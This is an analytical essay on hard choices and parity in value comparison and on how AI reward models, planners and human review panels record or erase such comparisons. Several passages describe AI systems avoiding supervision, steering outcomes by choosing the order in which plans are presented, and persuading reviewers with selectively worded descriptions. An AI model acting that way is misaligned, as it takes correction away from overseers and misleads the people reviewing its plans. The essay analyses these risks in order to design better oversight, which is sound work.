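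The principle in line 4 is the best candidate for rejection. To reject line 1, we would have to say that it matters which future goes with heads and which with tails, although nobody cares how the coin lands. Line 4 is persuasive mainly because it is true of options that we can rank. If P and Q always produced equally good results, neither could be the better plan. But a gap in preference isn't a judgement that two things are equal. An adviser who had seen the coin would recommend neither P nor Q to the panel, but that doesn't cancel the reason for taking the extra year.

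Even a panel that accepts Schoenfield's principle can safely approve P, because the principle implies only that P is not required and gives no reason to favour Q.

The dispute also depends on why the comparison is hard. Under ignorance or vagueness, Schoenfield's principle does not apply here, because at every weight P turns out better than Q on at least one side of the coin. Rabinowicz's analysis of parity also favours P if permissible preferences are complete and follow expected value, since each then ranks P above Q. P is therefore the better plan, although neither of its possible results is better than what Q would have produced. The implications are less clear if reason also permits gaps in preferences, because a reviewer with a gap has no ranking from which to calculate an expected value.

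Katie Steele's chapter in the same volume, *Incommensurability That Can(not) Be Ignored*, raises the question of when a chooser can ignore such difficulties. In Hare's case she can, because the coin is fair and A and B are equally likely under both plans, so it does not matter how she weighs one against the other. If heads has a 60 percent chance, P is more likely than Q to lead to a version of A, and her weighing matters again. P is then better only if the weight on closeness is below 1.16. On this scoring, the extra year makes P better at every weight only if the chance of heads is between about 47 and 53 percent, and a panel will rarely know the odds of two futures for humanity that precisely.

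## How AI systems record or erase hard comparisons

A planning system can weigh closeness against years of life only if somebody has given it the weights or it has learned them from people's choices. For large language models, these choices come mostly from annotators, whom developers ask to compare outputs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the usual procedure, in which the language model generates two answers and an annotator picks the one she prefers. Developers use many such picks to train a separate reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. They then retrain the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The annotator usually has no way to report that she cannot compare the two answers.

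A reward model gives each answer one number. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that an annotator picks x over y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. An answer one point ahead has a 73 percent chance, and one three points ahead has a 95 percent chance. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher than the other, so the scores satisfy completeness and trichotomy whatever the annotators had in mind.

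### How different annotators produce the same data

Suppose annotators compare the plans for A and B a hundred times and pick each plan 50 times. Any of these reasons could explain the split.

- Ignorance: the annotators don't know how good life in B would be, so they guess.
- Vagueness: they give closeness a low weight on some occasions and a high weight on others, and both weights fit what "better" means.
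- Incomparability: they find no ranking and pick something because they have to.
- Parity: they could reasonably prefer either future, and they drift towards one or the other.
- Indifference: they think A and B are equally good and toss a coin.

In each case the reward model gives A and B the same score, which is correct only for the indifferent annotators. The data would also look the same if half the annotators were certain A is better and half were certain B is.

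Adding A+ to the comparisons separates the indifferent annotators, who would pick it over B, from the undecided ones, who would still split evenly. But a reward model with one score per option cannot represent this difference. Suppose the undecided annotators pick A+ over A 95 percent of the time and split evenly on the other two pairs. To reproduce the 95 percent, the model would have to score A+ about 2.9 points above A, but to reproduce the even splits, it would have to give both the same score as B.

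If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. The reward model then predicts that people will pick A+ over B 66 percent of the time, and B over A equally often. A language model trained on these scores will learn to favour A+ over B and B over A, although the annotators had no preference in either case.

### When indecision looks like error

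Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that learns a person's preferences from forced choices and then has to decide whether to consult her. They extend a game devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The robot has a new plan that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the plan or switches the robot off and keeps the status quo. The robot aims only for the result that is better for her, but it has to estimate her values from her past choices.

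The human may make mistakes. In the model, she chooses as if someone had added a random amount to the value of each option. Benavoli and colleagues call her rational if these random amounts are negligible, and "bounded-rational" otherwise. Some invented numbers show why this matters. (They use fixed error rates, whereas in the model she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.)

Suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 to her and the status quo 5. If she never makes mistakes, deferring yields 10, the same as acting alone. If she chooses wrongly a tenth of the time, deferring yields 9.5 on average, so the robot does better by acting alone. Now suppose the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. Acting alone yields 6 on average. Deferring yields 7.5 if she never makes mistakes, 7.1 if she is wrong a tenth of the time, and 5.9 if she is wrong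 four times in ten. So the robot has reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her values and she is fairly reliable.

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a robot that learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her values never deferred, whereas robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

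They then consider a human who makes no mistakes but judges options by two values that sometimes conflict. She chooses by taking a weighted average of the values. The weight is drawn from a Beta distribution with little spread, so it varies slightly from one choice to the next around the weight she intends. Suppose her two values are the life points and closeness points of the three futures, she intends to weight them equally, and the weight typically varies by about 0.1. A is 20 points ahead of B on life and 20 behind on closeness, so she picks A half the time. A+ is 21 points ahead of B on life and 20 behind on closeness, so she picks it over B about 55 percent of the time. She always picks A+ over A, because A+ is better on life and equal on closeness.

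These are almost exactly the choices in the small improvement argument. Benavoli and colleagues prove that her choices have approximately the same mathematical form as those of a person with only one value who makes mistakes, most often when trading one good for another. A robot that assumes she has a single value will therefore mistake her indecision for unreliability, and will underestimate the benefit of asking her about the comparisons she finds hard. They conclude that if the robot is also certain of her values, it will always avoid her supervision.

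The result depends heavily on the condition about uncertainty. A robot that is uncertain may still defer to someone who looks unreliable, as in the example where the person was wrong a tenth of the time. A robot with no uncertainty has only a weak reason to defer even to a perfectly rational person, because asking and acting have the same result. Benavoli and colleagues show that any penalty for communicating makes asking worse than acting. So forced choices make supervision less attractive to the robot, but most of the danger comes from its certainty. The result also assumes a particular account of how people choose when they are torn, although Benavoli and colleagues note that other accounts have similar effects.

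They propose letting people report that two options are incomparable, and having the robot represent several values instead of one. The robot can then rule out an action only if another is better by the relevant standards, such as being better on every value. Under this rule, no alternative beats deferring to a rational human. But suppose the status quo leads to A, the robot's plan leads to B, and the two are incomparable. If the robot defers, the human will keep A, because B is not better. If it acts, the result is B, which is not worse, so the rule alone permits the robot to go ahead without asking. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot takes no action when it cannot rank its options, and this assumption protects the human in such cases.

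### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at the FAccT conference in 2026, Wang (2025) argues that the difficulty lies in how AI systems choose as well as in the data. Wang considers choices that would stay hard even with perfect information, and so sets ignorance aside. Wang uses "incommensurable" to refer to a gap in a person's preferences.

AI agents that pursue several objectives usually optimise in one of two ways. One is to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives. A self-driving car, for example, scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers choose the weights by trying them out in test scenarios, and nobody claims that they are the morally correct ones. Once the weights are set, any two paths are either ranked or tied. A system that uses a weighted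 sum therefore assumes completeness and cannot treat any pair of options as incommensurable.

The other method is to list the options on the Pareto front, meaning those that no alternative improves on in one respect without being worse in another. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of rules for allocating organs. Sharing organs over a wider area gives sicker patients a better chance of getting one, but transport takes longer and costs more. The researchers kept only the rules on the Pareto front and left the choice among them to policymakers.

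The front leaves many easy comparisons unresolved along with the hard ones. Suppose the only options are A and the future in which a hundred people share their memories. The second future is ahead on closeness, so both are on the front, even though almost everyone would say A is better. Wang's example of an easy comparison is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. The front also doesn't distinguish incommensurability from indifference. A shopper may find three apples and four oranges exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges, or she may be unable to compare the two bundles. Both bundles are on the front in either case.

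Measuring a system's confidence doesn't help identify incommensurability, because uncertainty or equality could just as easily lead it to give two options a 50 percent probability each.

Wang thinks this leads to three problems for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions and values.

The first, the blockage problem, arises because developers need precise weights for values such as efficiency and fairness, and there may be no correct ones. The problem would remain even if people settled all their moral disagreements. Wang imagines that all ethics experts agree about everything, including that several weightings are acceptable and that a particular choice is therefore hard. A system with a single weighting would still differ from the experts, because it would treat the choice as easy.

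The untrustworthiness problem is the least convincing of the three. If Sartre's student had chosen between his mother and the war without difficulty, we would think something was wrong with him, and Wang suggests that we would be similarly reluctant to trust a machine that never finds a choice hard. But Wang accepts that people have long let ordinary software choose for them without expecting it to hesitate, and our distrust of a system is not evidence that it chooses badly.

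The unreliability problem is that training data records the same choice whatever the reason for it. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking the matter over. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would solve this, because annotators would have to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, and few people are trained to do this. A small group of experts could use the button properly, but they would not represent the public.

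Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment suggests that a simpler "I can't say" button would work, because their subjects rarely confused that answer with "these are equal". Asking people why they can't say would be too much, but the button alone would separate indifference from ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity.

### Several scores in place of one

Wang proposes using several reward models to identify hard comparisons. The proposal borrows from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person's mind to a jury in which each member holds one permissible ranking. Each reward model would weight the objectives slightly differently, and the system would have a preference only when all the models agreed.

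With three reward models that give closeness weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the system prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It therefore passes the small improvement test in the same way as an undecided reviewer.

Wang proposes this as a concept and has not tested whether it works in practice. But Benavoli and colleagues show in a small simulation that a program can learn more than one set of values from choices. Their simulated chooser had two hidden values and could keep both options whenever each was better on a different value. From 100 choices among 60 options, the program recovered both values, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the choices. The program could recover both because the chooser did not have to pick a single option each time.

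Engineers already use robust optimisation, which allows for a range of weights. Wang distinguishes it from the ensemble by what the designers believe: those using robust optimisation assume that one weighting is correct but don't know which, whereas those using the ensemble assume that no single weighting is correct. The same three reward models would disagree about the same pairs in either case, so the ensemble can show that a comparison is hard but not whether the cause is ignorance, vagueness or parity.

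The result also depends on the designers' choice of weights. If they used 1.02, 1.2 and 1.5, every model would rank B above A, and the hard comparison would disappear.

### What language models do when asked to compare

Wang does not think the argument about optimisers applies directly to language models. A model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is not planning a holiday, and Wang describes its answer as a prediction of what a decision-maker would write. Language models can easily write "this is a hard choice" and list considerations on both sides. Two papers published in 2026 tested how they handle comparisons with no settled answer.

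Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B someone's stated preferences and asked what followed from them. Only some of the questions had an answer that followed logically from those preferences. All the questions were about stated rankings, not about which of two things is better.

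One group of questions concerned bundles. Suppose a person likes apples best, then pears, then plums, then figs. This doesn't tell us whether she would rather have an apple and a fig or a pear and a plum, because neither bundle is better item by item. All four models nearly always assumed that she would prefer the bundle with her favourite item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. Only a few responses said this was an assumption.

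Another group gave models some of a person's comparisons and asked whether she prefers one item to another. The answer follows if a chain of comparisons links the two items, as a over b and b over c link a to c. When there was no chain, Claude and Gemini tended either to answer anyway, using rough methods such as counting how many others each item beat, or to reject the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and declared two items incomparable when a chain existed.

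Hosseini and colleagues also tried adding "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer option. This generally helped the models recognise questions without an answer, and it helped Gemini with the chains. But Claude began to choose that option even when the answer followed from the comparisons. A developer who added such an option to a system for ranking futures would therefore need to check that the system chose it in the right cases. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

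In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) forced seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They also chose which of two people a runaway car should hit, using cases from the Moral Machine experiment. Each set had 50 items, and each model was given every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

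The researchers tested whether a single score per item, plus random noise, could explain the choices. If it could, the choices would satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity: when x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The undecided annotators in the example of the three futures violate this condition. They picked A+ over A 95 percent of the time and A over B half the time, so they should have picked A+ over B at least 95 percent of the time, but they did so only half the time.

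The models violated the condition too often for noise around a single score to explain the violations, even when the researchers kept the wording and item order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings, which treats the model as if, on each occasion, it either chooses at random or draws one of several rankings at random and chooses by that. They included random choice because models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. Applied to the annotators, a mixture that is half "A+, A, B" and half "B, A+, A" can preserve a pattern that single scores distort, because it gives even splits between B and either version of A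 but always puts A+ above A.

A mixture of rankings often, but not always, predicted the models' choices better than single scores did. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for human answers. Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on text by millions of people with incompatible values leaves a model with several value systems. But OLMo 3 7B also needed almost 5 rankings for the populations of American cities, a question with a correct answer. Inconsistent guesses about a fact can produce several rankings, so finding them doesn't show that a model has recorded a conflict of values.

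### Whether AI faces a hard limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses Chang's theory of parity to argue that some decisions are beyond AI in principle.

1. Every application of machine learning needs an objective function, which turns the good and bad aspects of a result into one number.
2. Two numbers can only be equal, or one can be larger than the other.
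3. Options on a par are neither equal nor better and worse.
4. So an objective function cannot represent a choice between options on a par, and AI cannot resolve such a choice.

He also concludes that, if Chang's theory is right, a system that learns a person's values by watching what she does may have no complete set of preferences to discover beforehand. On that theory, a commitment can create a new reason at the moment of choice.

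Goodman's main example is fairness. Suppose an algorithm recommends job applicants, and 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women who apply are good candidates. One definition of fairness requires that good candidates have the same chance of a recommendation whatever their sex. An algorithm that recommended exactly the 100 good candidates would meet this definition. Another definition requires that all male and female applicants have the same chance, and the same algorithm fails it because it recommends 60 men and 40 women. If it recommended 50 of each, it would have to turn down at least ten good men. Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three other plausible conditions also conflict in general. He concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them.

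The definitions do conflict, but that doesn't establish parity. "Fair" could be a vague word with several sharpenings, in which case choosing a definition would be like choosing a weight on closeness. The first line of the argument is also too strong, since Benavoli and colleagues' program learned two values without reducing them to one number. Systems with several scores can represent that neither option wins, but they still don't resolve the choice, so that part of Goodman's claim holds.

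### Handing the choice to a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in *AI Morality*, Chang expects machines to make more and more choices for us and thinks they should be able to recognise when options are on a par, then stop and wait for a person. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports that she described parity as a fourth possible output, alongside better, worse and equally good. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she warned that current systems assume trichotomy and force a solution, which may not be the one we want.

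Chang thinks a person must take part when a machine faces options that are on a par, because their parity never makes a coin toss permissible. When the machine instead faces uncertainty, incomparability or a vague concept, she thinks nothing about how the options compare forbids a coin toss.

This makes the proposal depend on the distinction that is hardest to draw. A machine that can only detect that a comparison is hard cannot determine whether it may toss a coin or has to wait. Asking a person in every such case would be safer. Chang's rule also seems too lenient about uncertainty, since a machine that tossed a coin would give up the chance to find out which option is better before choosing.

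Chang now leads a project at Oxford to put the idea into practice, with the roboticist Nick Hawes and funding from a British government programme on AI safety. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a recruitment system that will flag a hard choice between candidates. The hiring committee will then clarify which values matter most, and its answer will shape both this recommendation and the algorithm's later ones. The team is also developing an app, based on language models, that will identify a user's hard choices, take her through the values at stake and ask what she might commit to. The one-year project uses simplified "toy" models. The description gives aims and methods but no results, so there is no evidence yet that the system can tell parity from the other explanations.

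Wang objects that Chang and Goodman don't specify which kind of AI they mean, and that Goodman discusses only two branches of machine learning. Wang also objects that Chang assumes machines should face hard choices because we do, although nobody asked this of earlier software. Chang defines hard choices by the reasons a person has, whereas Wang thinks no existing AI responds to reasons. Wang's last objection is that neither makes a constructive proposal. This seems unfair to Chang, who proposes a specific change to how machines operate, though her chapter doesn't explain how a machine would recognise parity.

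Wang's most practical objection is that a person often can't be there to make the choice. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices in a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. Planning the future of humanity, by contrast, is a rare decision that nobody has to make in seconds. Wang accepts that the alignment problems deserve most attention where agents choose slowly and rarely.

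A system that has identified a hard choice could also pick at random, or it could resolve the choice itself, which for Wang means forming a preference through deliberation. Sartre's student could have done this by rethinking what mattered to him. Wang holds that no current AI agent can change its own objectives in this way, because even systems that modify themselves do so within a framework that people designed. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem and is not sure we should want to solve it. An agent that could revise its objectives might do so in ways we didn't intend, and people may want to make some trade-offs between values themselves. The main argument for solving it is that sometimes no human is available and a random choice would be inappropriate.

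An AI can also take a middle course, in which the person makes the commitment and the AI helps with what follows. Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that when options are on a par, AI can help someone who commits to one of them create new reasons for it. If Raz's undecided student committed to the clarinet, for example, an assistant might help her work out what the commitment involves and how to live up to it. Villiger denies that AI can make a choice rational if the values of the options don't already do so. An assistant that helps before the commitment, like the Oxford app, has a more delicate task, because the order in which it presents the values could affect which option the user commits to.

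## What human reviewers can judge, and what a better-informed AI could settle

Before a human panel reviews a list of plans, somebody has to decide which plans to include, how to describe them and what question the panel should answer. The panel can then reject, approve or rank the plans. To reject a plan, the members need to find only one available alternative that is better. To rank the whole list, they have to compare every pair. Approval is ambiguous, because it can mean that a plan is optimal (at least as good as every alternative) or only that it is maximal (no alternative is better).

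Suppose the list contains A, A+ and B. Even after the panel rejects A, it can't rank A+ against B. If it approves both and lets the AI system carry out either, the AI system makes the choice. The same thing happens if the panel sees plans one at a time and the AI system carries out the first one approved. The panel would approve whichever of A+ and B came first, so the AI system could decide the outcome by choosing the order. The panel can prevent this by insisting on seeing both plans together and reporting "we can't rank these" as a separate verdict.

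### Keeping planning apart from choosing

Eric Drexler proposed organising AI systems into an "open agency" with built-in review. People give a goal to several generative models, which produce many different plans. A variety of independent critics help people compare the plans, most of which are rejected. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while monitoring systems help people revise it. Drexler contrasts this with a single powerful agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. He divides the work by role rather than ability, so a very capable model could fill any role. He thinks people already use AI this way for small tasks such as planning a trip, where the AI suggests options and makes the reservations while the traveller oversees it.

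No system in this arrangement has to prefer A to B. The planners must also write down their plans, and Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. That rule helps when reviewers are ignorant of what a plan would do. It doesn't help much with A and B, because even if a planner explained perfectly how its plan leads to B, the members could still be unable to say whether B is better.

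The critics are the weak point. If the planners produce a thousand plans and the panel can read ten, the critics discard 990 before the panel sees them. A critic that gives each plan one score will settle many hard comparisons itself. If it gives closeness a weight of 0.5, for example, it will tend to discard plans like B, and the panel will never learn that it might have hesitated over them. Drexler wants the critics to be diverse and independent, which helps only if their disagreements reach the panel. A safer rule would let critics discard a plan only if they all agree that some remaining plan is better.

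Small steps have a similar limit. The panel would learn something about B from a five-year trial of memory sharing, and could stop the trial. But a panel that approves steps towards A one year and towards B the next risks the same kind of loss as the panel that approved A and then B−.

### Ignorance, and plans that look better than they are

When a planner searches widely, reviewers who lack facts are likely to overrate the plan they rate highest. Suppose it offers 100 plans, each worth exactly 50 points, and the reviewers' ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The chance that any one rating is at least 25 points too high is about 0.6 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is that far off is about 46 percent. The highest rating will on average be about 75, so a panel that approves the top-rated plan will on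 average expect about 25 points more than it gets.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that we should expect this disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. The error comes from picking the highest estimate, which is usually too high. The table gives the average amount by which the top plan is overrated when all the plans are equally good.

| Plans rated | Error of 10 points | Error of 5 points |
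|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 19 |

Halving the reviewers' error halves the overrating, while searching a hundred times as many plans increases it by only about half. So an AI system that supplies good information about the plans can more than offset the extra overrating from searching through many more of them. This assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, in which huge mistakes are extremely rare. If the reviewers are occasionally wrong by hundreds of points, a wide search will find those cases.

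The curse is weaker when the plans really differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, give figures for three options. When the options are equally good, the top one is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the figure is 0.54, and when they are three apart it is 0.07. (A mistake in the original simulation had made the middle figure look like 0.22.)

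The reviewers can correct for the curse by marking down high ratings, if they know how much of the variation between ratings is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), about AI systems that repeatedly pick the best of several changes to themselves, gives a general formula in which the overrating is proportional to the share of the variation that is error. Suppose the true values of the 100 plans also vary with a standard deviation of 10. The top rating will then be about 35 points above the average, and half of that, about 18 points, will be a real gain from searching.

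It is harder to correct for errors that differ from plan to plan. Suppose that 50 of the 100 plans lead to societies like today's, which reviewers can rate to within about 5 points, and the other 50 lead to strange ones like B, with an error of 15. All 100 are equally good. The top-rated plan will nearly always be a strange one, and the reviewers will overrate it by about 34 points. They would be approving it because they understand it badly. (The lowest-rated plan will nearly always be a strange one too, so the panel will also reject some strange futures unfairly.)

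Machines that rely on human judgements have a similar problem. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested robots that choose their movements by searching for the ones a learned scorer rates highest. When the robots searched harder, their actual performance fell on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, harder search hurt performance on only one task. The planner was quickest to exploit a scorer trained on 300 human judgements, making the robot pull at the air in front of a handle. A panel of reviewers can ask questions, but its members can make the same kind of mistake by approving a plan for a future that looks good but isn't.

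Expertise is not much protection against this error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at 55 papers from a leading management journal that proposed better ways to make a decision. All but two measured the benefit by estimating a model from data and using it to predict how well a policy would do, a method prone to the same error.

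One remedy is to have a second panel rate the winning plan without knowing that it won. The second panel will make new errors, and if these average out to zero, it will rate the plan at about 50. But if everyone in both panels overrates long lives, the second panel will repeat the first panel's mistake.

An AI system can reduce these errors by supplying facts and forecasts, but it may not be able to convey what life in B is like, for the reasons Paul gives about transformative experience. The reviewers also need grounds to trust what it tells them. They can check forecasts that come due within a few years, but a good record over five years is weak evidence that its forecasts for the next eight hundred are accurate. They can ask several systems, but systems that learned from the same text may share mistakes. The system that proposed a plan is the wrong one to ask if its developers trained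 it to get plans approved.

### Vagueness, and who writes the description

One AI system might describe B as a billion people who live for a thousand years and share memories. Another might describe it as 200 million minds, each spread over five bodies. Neither description is definitely false, but on the earlier scoring, A comes out better at every reasonable weight on closeness only under the second. Whoever writes the description can therefore settle the comparison by choosing one precise meaning of "person", and the panel may never notice the choice.

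This can happen without any intention to mislead. Wang points out that developers balance a language model's objectives during training, including when they train it on a written list of principles, so the trade-offs are already in place when the model starts to write. Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang described a related mistake. She argued that developers replace the value they care about with something easier to measure, and assume that the two will go together in a wide range of circumstances. Her example is a hiring program that looks for CVs like those of the current staff. In the case of the futures, years of healthy life may be a fair stand-in for flourishing when we compare two present-day societies, but B differs from those societies in just the ways that would stop healthy years and flourishing from going together.

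A well-designed system could list the sharpenings, rank the options under each one, and report which verdicts hold on all of them. Suppose we add a longer-lived version of B, in which people live for 2,000 years. The table covers weights on closeness from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Comparison | Each body is a person | Each group of five is a person |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ is better at every weight | A+ is better at every weight |
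| A+ and B | Depends on the weight | A+ is better at every weight |
| A and the longer-lived B | The longer-lived B is better at every weight | A is better at every weight |

The only verdict that holds across all the weights and ways of counting persons is that A+ is better than A. A system that varied the weight but always counted bodies would have reported that the longer-lived B is definitely better than A, which is wrong if "person" is vague in this way.

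So the list of sharpenings matters as much as the calculations. If the list leaves out an admissible sharpening, the system will report verdicts as settled when they aren't. If it includes an inadmissible one, clear comparisons will look unsettled. With a weight of 7 on the list, for example, the system would no longer count A as definitely better than the future in which a hundred people share their memories. Leaving out an admissible sharpening is the more dangerous mistake because the system then acts on a false verdict. Including an inadmissible one only gives the panel more to decide, though a panel that has to decide everything will soon stop reading carefully.

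An AI system can help with the list by collecting examples of how people use a word and pointing out cases they haven't considered. It can also work out which question to ask first. In the table, the answer about bodies and groups settles more than the weight does, because if the panel counts groups, the weight doesn't affect any of the three comparisons.

The AI can't work out the answer from the facts, because the current use of "person" doesn't cover people who share nearly all their memories. People have to decide how to extend the word, and their decision affects more than how they rank futures. If each group of five is one person, it presumably has one vote, and it would be odd to punish only one of the five bodies for a crime that all of them remember committing. A panel that decides the matter only to get through a list of plans would settle these questions without considering them.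 It would do better to settle them first, as questions about law and morality, and then work out what follows for B.

### Incomparability, and what rejection leaves

When futures are incomparable, the panel can still reject any plan that is worse than an available alternative. How many plans this rules out depends on the number of values at stake. Suppose 100 plans are scored on length of life and closeness, the two scores are unrelated, and the panel rejects a plan only if another one beats it on both. With the plans ordered from longest life to shortest, a plan survives if it scores higher on closeness than every plan before it. The first plan always survives, the second has a one in two chance, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. These chances add up to about 5 survivors on average.

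A similar calculation with five unrelated values instead of two leaves about 44 of the 100 plans. Rejection therefore rules out fewer plans as more values matter, and a great many matter to a future for humanity. The panel can reject more plans if it agrees on rough limits to the weights, because a plan that is slightly ahead on one value and far behind on four others will then usually lose.

No fact determines a ranking of the remaining plans. A better-informed AI system would know more about each of them but would still have to report that neither of two incomparable plans is better. If it recommends one anyway, the panel should ask why. The system may have found a consideration that everyone had missed, in which case the plans were comparable after all. Or it may have answered a different question, such as which plan is cheaper or more likely to succeed.

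The AI could more usefully look for a plan that beats both A+ and B. Suppose it finds Future E, which matches A+ on life (121) and B on closeness (30). E equals each plan on one value and beats it on the other, so the panel can approve E without ranking A+ against B. This works for every kind of hard comparison, as long as the two values cover what matters. Such a plan may not exist, since closeness may be possible only in small populations. And if the AI had to search through thousands of candidates to find E, the panel has reason to suspect that E looks better than it is.

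The panel also has to decide what happens if it approves nothing. Many procedures keep things as they are unless a new plan is better. This default favours futures like A, though it sounds neutral, because A can come about through a series of small changes that nobody submits for approval. B needs a deliberate decision, so a panel that can't rank the two would in practice be choosing A.

### Parity, and whose commitment counts

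If A+ and B are on a par, the panel has no right answer to find, so approval is a decision. On Chang's theory, a person can gain a new reason to choose an option by committing to it. According to Cheng, Chang holds that a machine might predict how someone would commit but can't make the commitment for them. Similarly, a bank may correctly predict that a customer will sign for a loan, but she owes nothing until she signs. So if Chang is right, the panel should ask people even when the AI system can predict their answers perfectly.

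It is less clear whom to ask, because the panel's own commitment gives no reason to anyone outside it. Suppose everyone alive votes instead, and 60 percent commit to A+ and 40 percent to B. The 40 percent still have no new reason to favour A+. They may have reason to accept the result because the vote was fair, but that is a different kind of reason, and it would be just as good if the futures were incomparable or the voters were merely ignorant. When a decision binds many people, their reason to go along with it seems to come mostly from the fairness of the procedure, rather than from commitment as in a personal choice.

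A defender of Chang could answer that groups can commit too. Two people who marry make one commitment together, and a nation that adopts a constitution perhaps does something similar. But these examples usually involve people who can refuse or at least leave, and nobody could leave A+ for B. A plan that let some communities share memories while others kept to themselves would respect more commitments than A+ or B, but it would be a third future that the panel would have to compare with the other two.

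Whatever procedure it uses, the panel should record that it *chose* A+, not that it found A+ better. Otherwise an AI system that learns from approvals will treat the choice as a ranking and offer the next panel more futures with separate minds. Plans like B will gradually drop off the list because of a decision that could just as reasonably have gone the other way.

### Resolving a comparison and changing the judge

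An AI system can get a panel to agree by changing what its members think, without resolving anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current systems persuade people. In four experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with an AI system, a human persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, some of them world champions. In the experiments about opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

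The elite debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the neutral chatbot did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and fundraisers who had worked for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

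The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that the other side had made things up. This is a problem for a panel that intends to rely on its own judgement of whether an AI system is telling the truth.

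Still, the results don't apply directly to human review. The participants were paid volunteers who heard from one persuader about ordinary political questions. A panel could hear the best case for each future, take as long as it liked and employ people to check the claims. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, though it was still larger than the human persuaders'.

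A system can also change people's views without being asked to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which talking to general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political opinions, in one case without any instruction to persuade, and another study in which AI advice changed people's moral stance. A planner whose developers reward it for approvals also has a direct incentive to sway the panel. It might write 100 descriptions of the plan for B and submit the one it predicts the panel will like best. If wording alone shifts the panel's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chosen description will add about 25 points, by the same arithmetic as before, even if every sentence is true.

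Resolving a comparison means giving the panel a reason that bears on which future is better. Telling the members how few births there would be in B does this, since they can check the claim and decide how much it matters. It is harder to tell from outside whether reviewers were given such a reason or merely persuaded, because either way a reviewer who was undecided now prefers A. One test is to divide the panel at random and have the same AI system argue for A to one half and for B to the other. If each half moves towards the future it heard argued for, the system can evidently produce either verdict, and neither verdict tells us much about the futures. If both halves move towards A, the case for A probably has some merit. The members should still check the facts, since a false claim could also have won over both halves.

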